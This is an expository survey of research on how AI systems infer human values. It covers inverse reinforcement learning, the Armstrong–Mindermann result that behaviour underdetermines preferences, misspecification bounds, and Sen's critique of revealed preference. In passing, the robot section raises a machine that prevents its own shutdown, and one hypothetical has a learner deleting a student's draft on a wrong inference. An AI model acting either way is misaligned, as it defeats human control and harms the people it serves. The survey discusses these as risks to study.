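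A system that can revise its values could make them worse. Spizzirri accepts that the system's values might drift away from human ones, that somebody might manipulate its development, and that checking it would be at least as hard as checking a closed system. Spizzirri responds that people can observe its development and intervene, as they do when a child's moral development goes wrong. But this assumes that the machine's behaviour reveals what is happening inside it, which Armstrong doubts. Spizzirri hopes that tools for examining neural networks will eventually help, but says that current ones are not good enough for the most advanced models.

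It is also unclear how anyone would tell moral progress from drift. If the overseers judge the machine by a fixed standard, that standard is closed, but if the standard can change along with the machine, they may miss a gradual decline. Spizzirri recognises that monitoring could itself become closed and leaves this problem to later papers, which are also meant to describe and test a design.

### Living with robots that keep learning

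Some robots already learn in an open-ended way, setting themselves new goals because something is novel or surprising. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that nobody can fully align such a robot. People disagree about who should choose its values, and values change over time. A short list of values is vague, a long one may contain conflicts, and values may be too complex to teach a robot in full. They also doubt that anyone could build a robot with a real moral sense, and point out that even such a robot's values might differ from ours.

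They therefore ask when people should accept the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. They compare this to designing a playground, where some children will fall whatever the designer does. A designer can still make sure that they don't fall far or land on something hard. The risk from a robot is acceptable, in their view, if it meets three conditions:

- It is limited, which depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether anyone can undo it.
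- It is justified to the people who bear it, who should also be able to get protection or compensation.
- People can reassess it as circumstances change, for example if hotter summers make a metal slide dangerous.

van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots gradually. Take a robot that fetches things for patients. Its developers would first test what it can do, and remove misleading features such as eyes that cannot see. Experts would then decide whether a hospital is a suitable place for it. Staff there would supervise what it learned and put a stop to unwanted habits. Only then could patients have one at home, where it could learn new behaviour only within the limits set in the hospital.

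Van Lier and colleagues model people's relationship with robots on the one they have with pets, rather than with children. People live safely with dogs that do not share their values because they know roughly what dogs can do. The authorities can require a licence for dangerous animals or take them away from their owners, and van Lier and colleagues suggest similar rules for robots.

This approach requires a robot to stay within its limits as it keeps learning, though not to acquire human values. The paper does not explain how to guarantee that the robot will stay within those limits. The approach also works only if people can still stop the robot. A dog may bite, but it cannot prevent its owner from calling for help. Van Lier and colleagues say that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. By their own standard, nobody should release a machine that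 might become able to prevent people from shutting it down.

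## A person observed completely: why behaviour does not fix values

A machine that lived with people for decades would see far more of their behaviour than any robot arm or building assistant has. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano considers the extreme case of a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences. Its task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because nothing is left to observe, but considers it far from solved. Interviewing the person would not help, because the table already contains their answer to every question and the machine must still work out which answers to believe.

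Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a complete record of a person's behaviour does not alone determine what the person wants.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the human model, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. If π is the policy in the table, a pair fits it when

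p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a human model p such that the pair (p, R) fits π. To prove this, let p be the human model that returns π whatever reward function it receives. All the pairs that fit π predict the same actions in every situation, so no further observation can distinguish between them.

Suppose a man only ever faces two situations. He takes his umbrella when it rains and leaves his sunglasses at home when the sun shines. Most people would guess that he wants both but forgets the sunglasses. The table compares this explanation with four others.

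| Explanation | Reward in rain: take / leave umbrella | Reward in sun: take / leave sunglasses | Human model | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Does what is best in rain, forgets in sun | Hand him both |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Acts this way whatever he wants | None needed |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the highest reward | Umbrella only |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the lowest reward | Sunglasses only |
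| Forgetful, reversed | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Does what is worst in rain, forgets in sun | Keep both from him |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. A program could produce them from the policy with no other information about people. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair changes the sign of those rewards and assumes that he always does what he likes least. The last row changes the forgetful explanation in the same way.

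All five explanations predict his behaviour perfectly, but they imply different ways to help him, which together cover every possible combination of umbrella and sunglasses.

A cautious machine might look for a plan that does fairly well whatever the man wants. A plan's *regret* is the best total reward available minus the total the plan achieves. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret is 2 in each situation, or 4 across the two situations. Any fixed choice of what to hand him risks a regret of 4. Choosing by coin toss each time limits the average regret to 2, and no plan can guarantee less.

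Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Everitt and colleagues' work on machines that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. This bound concerns the least favourable reward function and does not mean that a machine would usually do so badly. But without an assumption about which reward functions are likely, there is no basis for expecting the machine to do better.

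If the commuter were perfectly rational, an observer could reduce the remaining ambiguity by watching them on a different road network. That would not reduce the ambiguity here, because the table already covers every road network.

Looking inside the person's head might help, but it requires assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only four tens would beat, and she stays in the game even though Bob is betting as if he had them. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and be judging her chances by his confidence. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, a variable called "chance of winning, from the cards" would suggest that she wants the money, assuming the name was accurate, but a brain has no named variables.

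### Why simple explanations do not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The standard way to make this precise is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. One might hope that the degenerate pairs would turn out to be long and contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are among the shortest:

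1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can compute the policy by applying the human model to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy.
2. Given the policy, a short program can build any of the degenerate pairs. These pairs are therefore hardly longer than the policy.

Suppose the shortest description of the policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each conversion takes 200. No pair that fits can be shorter than 999,800 bits, and no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 400 bits longer than the simplest explanation, a tiny difference on this scale. Reversing an explanation adds even fewer bits, because it only takes two minus signs. So a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish between what a person wants and the exact opposite.

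Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and the policy does not contain that information. In one experiment, people offered more or less money for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number. This effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to give its size in each case.

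People's judgements of rationality also vary. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some of them change their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that matched one person's judgement would therefore reflect the person judging as well as the person observed.

These claims do not all have the same standing.

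| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some human model | Proved |
| Any plan risks at least half the worst possible regret | Proved |
| Degenerate pairs are close to the simplest that fit | Proved if the programming language makes the conversions short |
| A reversed pair is about as simple as the original | Proved on the same condition |
| Reasonable pairs are clearly more complex than degenerate ones | Argued, not proved |

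The condition about language matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone who already knew the correct pair could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for it, and a preference for short programs would then select it immediately. Changing languages alters all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann's condition is plausible for ordinary languages, where reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list takes only a few lines.

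The last claim in the table is harder to prove because it depends on what counts as a reasonable explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that formally defining "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem. Their main conclusion holds even if the claim is false, because a preference for simplicity would still not rule out the degenerate pairs or the reversed one.

Other definitions of simplicity do not clearly help. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent pair is still close to the simplest, and so are the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the human model can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the human model and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures that are indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. Commenting on Armstrong's essay about the same result, *Humans can be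 assigned any values whatsoever*, Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to machine learning's methods for discouraging complicated answers, although Shah expects those to be insufficient too.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a person's real values or as a mistake. Armstrong's essay illustrates why with a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The outsider may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to do what it always wanted, or changed what it enjoys. All three descriptions fit, even though we know the agent's complete program.

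One objection is that people infer each other's values all the time. A commenter on the essay points out that markets, relationships and walking down the street depend on reading other people's intentions. Another replies that this works mainly between people who are similar. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in these judgements. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour.

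A plausible example is the assumption ten-month-olds seem to make that someone who works harder to reach a goal values it more. Even if infants learn this from their own experience of moving around, they have evidence that a machine lacks, because they know what it is like to want something and try to get it.

If people share such assumptions, developers could try to build them into a machine. Several commenters think a few obvious ones would be enough. One argues that when he picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, his choice rules out any reward function that favours the stabbing. This follows only if he was not acting against his own wishes. Armstrong replies that excluding particular reward functions is easy, but that so many remain that finding the right one would take a huge amount of added information. The commenter objects that Armstrong has shown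 only that one constraint, simplicity, fails, which is not evidence that all the others will.

If we make the obvious assumption that the man with the umbrella usually acts in his own interest, we can rule out the anti-greedy and reversed explanations. If we also assume that he wants something, we can rule out the indifferent one. The greedy explanation remains, and it implies that he prefers to go without sunglasses. To rule it out, the machine needs to know something about forgetting.

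Shah points out that even a mild assumption can be wrong. Suppose a machine assumes that people are better at getting what they want than someone acting at random. If people's actions are making a terrible future more likely, for reasons nobody yet understands, the machine might infer that people want that future.

Other people's values could also provide a starting point. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research from a Swiss summer programme on existential risk, notes that nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to hurt others unnecessarily, so a machine need not learn this again for each person. This would reduce the data needed. But the machine must have learned the shared values from somebody. If it learned them from behaviour, it needed a human model for those people as well, and a mistake common to everyone would look like a shared value.

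### When the human model is nearly right

A more realistic worry is that a sensible human model will be slightly wrong, since nobody would assume in practice that people are anti-greedy. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A machine that instead attributes the delay to a strong preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

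A model can predict behaviour well and still make this kind of error. Suppose a violinist practises scales every day for 60 days and plays at an audition on the 61st. A model in which she practises because she loves scales predicts her behaviour correctly on 60 of the 61 days. A second model, in which she is preparing for the audition but rests every seventh day, has her goal right but predicts only 53 days correctly. A learner that chose the more accurate model would get her values wrong, and would encourage her to keep playing scales even if the audition were cancelled.

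Christiano argues that the model of mistakes is therefore the most important part of value learning. A machine meant to do better than people must decide which parts of their behaviour to discard, and predicting that behaviour accurately does not help it decide. In narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational for a simple model of error to work. Christiano doubts that the same holds for designing a city or running a company. Cognitive science might eventually provide a better model, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question of what a person really wants is not well defined.

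### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. They measure that function's error on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the true and inferred reward functions rank all policies in the same order. At 1, the order is reversed, and at about 0.5 the two are practically unrelated.

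For noisy rationality, they prove an exact condition. The error is certain to stay below a chosen limit only if the person always behaves like a noisily rational person whose values differ from the person's own by no more than that limit. The student fails this condition if no change in values that small would make a noisily rational person start the paper so late.

The condition is hard to apply directly, so Skalse and Abate also work out what happens when the learner gets one thing wrong.

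| What the learner has wrong | Smallest error it can guarantee under noisy rationality |
|---|---|
| β, by any amount | 0 |
| The discount factor, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| The effects of actions, by any amount | No guarantee below 0.5 |
| The person's policy, by a small amount | No guarantee below 1 |

The result for β comes from their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A wrong β only rescales the rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Assuming perfect rationality works less well than assuming noisy rationality. Except in the simplest possible case, it cannot guarantee a very small error even when the assumption is correct, because a person's best policy does not show how the person would rank the others.

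The result for the discount factor is surprising, because even a tiny mistake removes the guarantee. Suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 0.5 to her, or stop at a café on the way. Reaching the café and walking home from it are both worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. It could then infer that reaching the café is worth 90 and walking home from it is worth −100:

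- with the learner's discount factor: 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0
- with her real discount factor: 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1

As long as the learner uses a discount factor of 0.9, the inferred rewards predict her behaviour exactly. But a machine that used them with her real discount factor would take her to the café, because 1 is more than 0.5.

A mistake about the effects of actions works in a similar way. If the learner thinks a gamble has a 50% chance of success, it cannot distinguish between someone who values success at 10 and failure at −10 and someone with the opposite values, because the gamble is worth 0 on average to both. If the real chance is 60%, the gamble is worth 2 to the first person and −2 to the second.

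Small errors in the observed policy are most likely to reverse the inferred preference when a person is almost indifferent. Under noisy rationality with β at 1, someone who very slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by a fraction of a percentage point could get the preference backwards. This mistake would do very little harm to a nearly indifferent person. It would do more harm to someone who had a strong preference but chose carelessly, because their choices could look just as random.

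These worst-case theorems prove that a learner *can* go badly wrong after a small mistake, not that it usually will. In the café example, a learner that preferred small rewards would never infer 90 and −100. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single counterexample defeats a guarantee under their definition. They suggest limiting the reward functions that the learner considers, or requiring only a high probability of success. The first option is risky because it might exclude the true reward function.

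Experimental results are somewhat more hopeful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, *Human irrationality* (2021), which found that wrong human models can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The study also describes how a bias can make behaviour more informative. In one example, a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two nearby rewards was larger, so their behaviour would reveal nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person risks falling in to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer which reward the person prefers.

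### Learning people's mistakes from data

A machine could try to learn a model of the human instead of choosing one in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, which moved around small grids containing squares of positive and negative value. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their actions with some randomness.

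A neural network learned how a demonstrator turned rewards into actions, and the researchers then used it to work out the rewards. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way on every grid. That assumption alone was not enough, because a demonstrator that always sought rewards would still look the same as one that always avoided the opposite rewards. In one version, the researchers revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In another, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, assuming the demonstrators were close to perfect.

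The table shows how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, averaged over all 12 demonstrators.

| How the network modelled the demonstrator | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
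| Learned, with no starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a standard model. The last row illustrates the no-free-lunch result in practice. Without a starting assumption, the network inferred almost worthless reward functions, even though it predicted behaviour better. For a perfect planner on grids with rearranged walls, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the network that started by assuming perfect planning.

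The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered a reward function worth 98% of the maximum, while the network that learned from known rewards reached 87%. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues conclude that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Their detailed results also show that some mistakes in a human model matter much more than others. The exact algorithm assumed perfect planning, but it still reached about 96% with demonstrators that gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The researchers think this is because these demonstrators usually reached the best square, and the task required almost nothing beyond finding that square. The same algorithm reached only 9% with a demonstrator that planned perfectly but sometimes chose at random.

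All the demonstrators were programs, and real people are unlikely to have the same biases in every task. Researchers would also need to know some people's true rewards, or how close to perfect their behaviour is. Researchers can make a good guess about a tennis player trying to win, but guessing is much harder for someone choosing a career.

### Using limits on how badly people do

Another way to narrow down the possible reward functions is to assume a limit on how far people fall short of the best they could do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets such a limit for each demonstrator and keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. These functions form a *feasible reward set*. The method does not need a model of how people make mistakes.

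Suppose two drivers want the same things, but one takes route A and the other takes route B. If A is at most 1 point worse than the best route, B is at most 1 point better than A. If B is at most 2 points worse than the best route, A is at most 2 points better than B. The value of B minus the value of A is therefore between −2 and 1. Each new driver can narrow this range but never widen it.

Kim and colleagues prove that the demonstrations can reveal the best behaviour even if no demonstrator comes close to it. This works only if the demonstrators together cover enough different situations and some of the limits are tight enough to exclude each seriously wrong reward function. In one test, 20 simulated demonstrators each knew about only one of 20 shortcuts across a grid. The researchers measured how far the true best policy fell short of the best score possible under the inferred reward function.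 With their method, the average shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to what demonstrators do often, and most of these demonstrators missed most of the shortcuts.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on five simulated demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores were higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The average over tests with one to five demonstrators was 70%. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

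Their proofs do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the limits provide information that is not in the behaviour. A limit on the man with the umbrella could rule out the anti-greedy explanation, under which he always does the worst thing possible, but not the indifferent explanation, under which every action is worth the same and he cannot fall short. Kim and colleagues deal with this by choosing the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

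The proofs also require the limits to be correct and all the demonstrators to share the same true reward function. A limit that is too strict can exclude that function, while one that is too loose excludes very little. When the true reward function is known, as in a test, researchers can calculate how far each demonstrator falls short. For someone's choice of job or friends, they would first need to know what is best for that person, which is what the machine was supposed to learn. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking how well the system performs, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good performance.

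## When choices do not show what a person values

Suppose a machine with a correct human model inferred a reward function that gave the right score to every option a person ever faced. The scores would show how much better one option was than another, but they might not show why. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such scores could amount to a person's values.

### A nurse who stays late

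A nurse's shift ends at eight, but she stays until nine with a frightened patient. She may think it is her duty, feel sorry for the patient, fear her manager, be in the habit of staying or want the overtime pay. A model that scores staying above going home is consistent with all five explanations, but how best to help her depends on which is true. If she stays for the money, she would probably welcome more late shifts, but if she stays out of fear, the hospital should deal with her manager.

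Further observations could separate some of the explanations.

| Change | Likely reason for staying, if she now goes home |
|---|---|
| The hospital stops paying overtime | Pay |
| The manager is away and will not find out | Fear |
| She moves to a ward with a different routine | Habit |
| The patient is rude to her | Kindness |
| A trusted colleague offers to take over | Duty or kindness |

These tests can mislead when the nurse has two reasons to stay and either would be enough. If she stays out of duty and for the money, she will still stay when the pay stops, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she never cared about the money. Five possible reasons can combine in 31 ways, and no hospital could try enough changes on one nurse to tell them all apart.

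Duty and kindness are the hardest motives to tell apart. Either could lead her to stay even when she is unpaid, unobserved and on an unfamiliar ward. If she stays with a rude patient, she may be acting from duty, or she may be unusually kind. If she refuses her colleague's offer, she may be keeping a promise to the patient that she would stay herself. An observer who did not hear the promise would have to ask her why she refused.

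### Sen's critique of revealed preference

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen similarly distinguished sympathy from commitment. The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. People who act from commitment may choose something that is worse for them, so a machine that treated the nurse's choices as a guide to her welfare might arrange more late evenings for her when she badly needed rest.

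*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) criticises *revealed preference*, the theory that people's choices show what they prefer. If you choose x when you could have had y, economists say that you have revealed a preference for x, and they assign x a higher utility. Anyone whose choices are consistent then appears to be maximising their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. The conclusion that people pursue their own interests therefore follows from the definitions rather than from evidence about people.

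Sen argues that inferring preferences from choices alone assumes too little, because there are other sources of information about what people prefer. He argues that it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

The theory does rule out inconsistent choices, but even inconsistency is hard to identify. Someone who orders fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday may like variety or have changed their mind. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

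Suppose a host offers a guest a small apple and a medium one. The guest would enjoy the medium one more but politely takes the small one. If the plate also held a large apple, she would take the medium one. No fixed scores for the three apples can produce both choices, because the first requires the small apple to score higher than the medium one and the second requires the opposite. Yet she is following a simple rule of never taking the biggest. In one of Sen's own examples, a guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two.

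*Rational Fools* includes a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy is angry, although he admits that he would have taken the small one himself. Sen explains that he would have done so from commitment, because if he had wanted the other boy to enjoy the large apple, he would have had nothing to complain about. In a book chapter, Peacock interprets the story as a case of following a norm and discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubts that it shows commitment at all. Under any of these interpretations, the first boy would have chosen the small apple, and the evidence about his motive comes from his anger.

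The essay's title refers to a person with only one ranking of options to describe their welfare, moral views and actual choices. Such a person may be consistent but "must be a bit of a fool", a line quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

### Addiction and other unwanted choices

An addicted person's choices may conflict. Someone may buy cigarettes every morning and also ask friends not to give them any. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) repeats a well-known philosophical example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. A single score for the drug can't represent both desires.

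Sotala also describes a test in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only two, even though they understand the rule. A learner that assumed the children were getting what they wanted would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

Wanting something and liking it are separate processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala suspects that people's important values are closer to liking, because wanting something without liking it may be a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. Even if a brain scan showed that a smoker craved cigarettes without enjoying them, someone would still have to decide whether enjoyment was the better guide to the smoker's values.

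Some economists have tried to repair revealed preference by excluding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that choices alone do not show which conditions to exclude. They point out that someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Excluding the second case requires a judgement about which influences are legitimate.

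### Reasons and the order among values

A list of scores also leaves out how one value depends on another. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. The paper proposes this formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of the impacts of o on other outcomes

Here r(o) is the value of *o* for its own sake. The impact of *o* on another matter, such as whether Miriam gets flu, is the expected value of that matter if *o* happens minus its expected value if *o* doesn't happen.

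Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0. She thinks the vaccine reduces her risk of flu from 15% to 5%, so its impact is −5 − (−15) = 10. If a sore arm from the shot is worth −1, being vaccinated is worth 9 in total.

A learner that watched Miriam go to the clinic might give vaccination itself a reward of 9, which would predict the visit correctly. But if she then found out that she was already immune, the real value of vaccination would fall to −1, and the learner would still book her an appointment. It would also have no reason to warn her that a colleague had flu.

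An IRL system with a model of what causes flu could avoid this by attaching the penalty to the illness and calculating the vaccine's value from that penalty. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools for this, but knew of no IRL method that represented such a hierarchy of values. The system would still need evidence beyond one clinic visit, such as seeing Miriam avoid people with flu or hearing her explain why she went.

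A person's reasons for valuing something can also rest on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless. A machine that has stored this reason can tell them about the risk, but one that has stored only a high score for smoking will help them get cigarettes.

### Norms that depend on what came before

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that inverse reinforcement learning alone is not enough to learn moral and social norms. One problem is that a norm may depend on what has already happened, while a standard reward function depends only on the present situation, the action and its immediate result. They prove this with an abstract three-state example.

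The waiter works in a kitchen and a dining room with a corridor between them. After leaving either room, he must go through the corridor to the other room without turning back. The correct direction from the corridor therefore depends on which room he has just left.

For any standard reward function, there is a best policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A waiter with that policy would always turn the same way in the corridor and break the rules half the time. The reward function could give both turns the same value, but then he would have no reason to follow the rules.

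This case is easy to solve, because the state can include the last room he was in. But each yes-or-no fact the learner has to remember can double the number of states, so 20 facts could multiply it by about a million. If every state included the person's whole history, no state would occur twice, and the learner could not apply what it had seen to anything new. Arnold and colleagues point out that the learner could store only the morally relevant facts, but that IRL does not identify which those are.

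People may also break the norm that the machine is supposed to learn. In another of their examples, a shopper can pay $30 for a trinket they value at $60, or steal it and face a penalty of 100 if caught. Buying is worth 30, and stealing is worth 60 − 100 × the chance of getting caught, so stealing is worth more whenever that chance is below 30%. A learner that watched such shoppers would learn to steal, although the shoppers might well agree that stealing is wrong.

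People can also follow the same norm in very different ways. If someone is in pain, one person may call a nurse and another may rush over and hold their hand. A learner given only the actions may treat these as opposite preferences.

Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms explicitly in logic. The machine would maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy the norms. People could teach it norms in words, and it could also infer some from examples of behaviour. It would use those examples to infer rules governing sequences of events, instead of a reward function.

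### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended value pluralism, the view that people have many ultimate values, that these can conflict, and that no single measure can settle every conflict. A reward function, by contrast, puts everything on one scale. Spizzirri's argument against fixed descriptions of human values relies on a claim similar to Berlin's.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. The paper calls this a *preferential gap*.

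A small improvement to one option shows how a gap differs from a tie. If the two countries were exactly equal in value, an extra €500 a year in the secure country should be enough to make the person choose it. Someone with a preferential gap could readily take the better-paid of two similar jobs, yet find that the €500 made no difference to the choice between countries.

A person may have to choose between options they cannot compare. For example, someone deciding where to live may be unable to say whether the security of one place matters more to them than the freedom of another, but they still have to live somewhere. A learner that sees them board a plane to the more secure place may conclude that they value security more than freedom, because it observes the decision but not their inability to compare the options. If two options are equally good for the person, the learner can pick either,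 but if the person cannot compare them, it should probably leave the choice to them.

Some reward functions can represent cases where neither option is clearly better. One kind keeps a separate score for each value, and another gives each option a range instead of a single number. If staying is worth between 3 and 8 and leaving between 4 and 7, neither is clearly better, and adding 0.1 to one of them does not change that. But a learner that sees only final decisions may have trouble inferring how wide the ranges are.

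### Situations nobody has faced

American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". When aeroplanes were invented, it became unclear whether owners could forbid flights overhead. As Sotala recounts, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Before aeroplanes existed, nothing landowners did could have shown what they would think of such flights. But someone who knew why they cared about owning land could have guessed that most would lose little if planes passed high above it.

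De Font-Reaulx is optimistic about such inferences. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and almost everybody values health. A music service can predict which songs someone will like from other listeners' choices, but no such data exist for unprecedented events. A machine could still work out that people would want to avoid a new kind of catastrophe by reasoning from what almost everybody values. De Font-Reaulx concludes that, because most values follow from more basic ones, the complexity of value is a smaller obstacle than many researchers assume.

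This works best when the new situation threatens something that nearly everyone values. It is less useful when two values conflict, as property and travel did over the aeroplanes, because knowing people's reasons does not show how much weight each value should have. There may also be no settled answer. Sotala notes that the order in which people think through moral dilemmas could affect their conclusions, so a person's view of a new technology may depend on what they considered first.

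### Richer models of value

Much alignment research uses preferences in place of values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. They searched for work that cited four influential papers, most of which are about training AI on human preferences, so the 82% figure is probably higher than the share in the whole field.

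Smart and colleagues also judged that 66% of the papers had a "thin" idea of values and only 3% a "thick" one. A thin concept, such as "better", only evaluates something, while a thick concept, such as "honest" or "healthy", also describes it. The raters agreed on this question only 53% of the time, so the 66% and 3% figures are much less reliable than the finding about preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The nurse would first *evaluate* her options by separate standards, such as whether the patient is calm, whether she has kept her promise and whether she is too tired to drive home. She would then *commensurate* them, or weigh them against each other where she can. Finally, she would *decide*. The model allows for habits that skip the first two stages and for comparisons she cannot make.

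A machine could try to infer her standards from her decision, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not contain enough information. They suggest that language models could help, because they have learned from text how people use words such as "helpful". They also argue that alignment should aim for a general-purpose assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected, instead of maximising the satisfaction of its user's preferences. This makes it less important to infer each person's values exactly, but somebody has to organise the negotiation and decide who takes part.

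Edelman and colleagues argue that writing values down in ordinary language is not enough. They imagine a student who asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Their *thick models of value* would restrict what counts as a value and record how values support one another. For example, a model might include only things that are part of living well, and exclude mere means such as acquiring wealth. It might also record that respect for the other person explains when honesty should come before tact.

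One early method uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They hope to specify the form of values without dictating their content, but the two are hard to separate. For example, someone who sees wealth as an end in itself would object to a form that excludes it.

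Sotala draws on psychology to define human values as concepts that group situations in which people have received rewards, and that people have come to value for their own sake. The rewards include food, pleasant emotions and moral intuitions, and at least part of a concept's value lies in the feelings attached to it. A machine would map what a person finds rewarding and how they feel about different concepts, then predict how they would feel about something new.

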